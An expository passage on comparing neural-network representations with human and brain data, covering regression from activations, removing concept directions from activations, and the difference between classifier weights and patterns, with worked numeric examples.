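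Researchers searched for pairs of directions, one in the network and one in the brain, along which activity varied together. They found the directions using one set of photographs, then correlated the paired values on another set. The network and the visual cortex shared information across thousands of dimensions. The network shared more dimensions with early visual regions than with later ones, and many of those it shared with early regions depended on where things were in the image.

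Shen and colleagues note that many of these dimensions have little variance and so would contribute little to a comparison of similarity matrices. An embedding with 50 or 70 columns will therefore miss much of this structure. Thousands of dimensions don't imply thousands of nameable properties, because the dimensions are orthogonal and, like principal components, may not match the properties that people would name.

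### Reading a missing property from the activations

If a property has no column in the embedding, a researcher can still look for it in the activations. Muttenthaler and colleagues took 45 dimensions from a VICE embedding fitted to human choices and used linear regression to predict each one from the activations of a wide range of networks. For most networks, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most for human choices, and less of the variance in the others.

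Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover, but sports-related and royal objects were much harder, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on images with text, and a very large transformer trained on about three billion images, did best on almost every concept.

A linear transformation that gives more weight to whatever predicts human choices substantially improved the networks' match with people on objects not used to fit it. It also improved the match with two other sets of human similarity judgements. The best networks reached 60 to 61.5% on the odd-one-out task, compared with about 64% for the human embedding. So the activations contain human-like distinctions that get less weight in the untransformed similarities. VGG-16's flawed "animal" dimension, for example, doesn't show that the network can't separate animals from cages.

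A failed regression is weaker evidence than a successful one. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried only linear methods, so the network might still encode royal objects nonlinearly. THINGS may also contain too few royal objects to fit a good regression. Even a successful regression shows only that the network encodes a property, not that the property affects its output. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes this distinction between erasing a concept, which tests whether an attribute can still be recovered from the activations, and replacing an internal state with one from another input, which tests whether that state has the expected effect on the output.

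### Removing a dimension from the network

The VGG-16 study removed dimensions only from the embedding. To find out whether the network uses a dimension, a researcher would have to remove it from the activations and measure the change in the network's own classifications. If w is the dimension's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

a′ = a − (a · w) w

and the score of category k changes by −(a · w)(vₖ · w), where vₖ contains the last layer's weights for that category.

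Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. They used non-negative factorisation to find ten directions for each category in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50. They then removed directions and measured the change in the margin, which is the difference between the scores of two categories.

Suppose a · w is 2 for a photograph of a beagle, and the direction's weight is 0.5 for "beagle" and 0.8 for "English foxhound". Removing the direction lowers the beagle score by 1.0 and the foxhound score by 1.6, so the beagle's lead grows by 0.6. Visser and colleagues found a direction like this, which came from images of beagles but favoured "foxhound" over "beagle". Several other directions raised both scores, probably because they represented features that hounds share. A direction can therefore change two scores a lot but hardly affect which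 one is higher.

Across 202 pairs of categories, removing the two directions with the largest calculated contributions to the margin changed the margin more than removing random directions did.

Earlier research also suggests that networks depend on directions of this kind. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured how much units matter by setting their values to zero and recording the loss of accuracy. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) instead removed directions found by non-negative factorisation, and accuracy fell dramatically. Networks that had not memorised their training data lost little accuracy under random removals but much more when these directions were removed.

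All of these directions came from the activations, so the results don't show what would happen with a column from VICE or SRF. A test of whether the network uses a dimension also has to measure an effect in the network itself. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reconstructs a category score as a sum of contributions from concepts, subtracts the largest ones and measures how far the score falls. The fall equals the sum of the subtracted contributions by definition, so it doesn't show whether CLIP itself depends on those concepts.

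### Finding the direction to remove

To remove a column of an embedding from the network, a researcher first has to estimate its direction. The weights from the regression used to predict loadings for new images may not give a good estimate, because weights that predict a property well can be a poor direction for removing it.

Suppose unit 1 measures food plus background, unit 2 measures only background, and the two properties are independent. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 predicts food best, so the regression weights are (1, −1). But increasing an image's food value by 1 changes the activations by (1, 0). For an image with a food value of 1 and a background value of 2, the activations are (3, 2), and removing the food should change them to (2, 2).

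| Method | Edited activations |
|---|---|
| Remove everything along the regression weights | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Remove everything along (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Calculate the amount of food with the weights, then subtract that amount times (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

Subtracting along the regression weights changes unit 2, so any category score that depends on the background would change even though only the food should have been removed. Removing everything along (1, 0) also deletes the background from unit 1. The third method removes only the food because it uses the weights to calculate how much to subtract, then subtracts that amount along (1, 0).

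Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this difference in real networks, including VGG-16. They compared the direction obtained by predicting the activations from the property, which they called a pattern, with the weights of a classifier that predicts the property from the activations. To know the true direction, they made pairs of images with and without a property, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern was closer to the true direction, although the classifier weights separated the two groups of images better. A high R² for predicted loadings therefore does not guarantee that the regression weights are safe to use for removal.

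If most food in the photographs is on white plates, the pattern for "food" will include activations for plates. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves the general result that a pattern also changes whatever is correlated with its property. Using photographs of food without plates, and plates without food, would reduce the error.

A fair test would compare removing a dimension with removing random directions that have the same variance. If "food" is a good name for a dimension and the network uses it, removing that dimension should lower the scores for "pizza" and "bagel" much more than the score for "hammer", and more than removing a random direction would.

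### Is a partial description still useful?

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy feature that dominated their small networks determined one of the outputs. The network trained on both features resembled the one trained on the easy feature alone because the two networks shared part of their computation. By a common standard in neuroscience, a pattern of activity represents a piece of information if the information can be reliably read from the pattern and changing the pattern alters behaviour as expected. A dimension can meet this standard even if the embedding omits others that also meet it.

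The amount of variance a feature explains can also affect what a new classifier learns from a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their small networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. An embedding of the strongest features could therefore help to predict what such a classifier will learn.

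Interventions can confirm the dimensions in an embedding but do little to reveal missing ones, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same methods that missed the weaker features. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms and make the tested one seem like the only cause. A description that works on familiar images may fail on harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier research in which transformers simplified to a few principal components remained accurate on familiar data but failed on harder tests.

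The omissions matter more for some questions than for others. Someone can learn a lot from 50 columns about the main ways in which a network groups photographs, but can't rule out that a classifier relies on watermarks just because none of the columns represents them. Adding watermarks to a few hundred photographs and measuring the change in the category scores would be a much better test of that.
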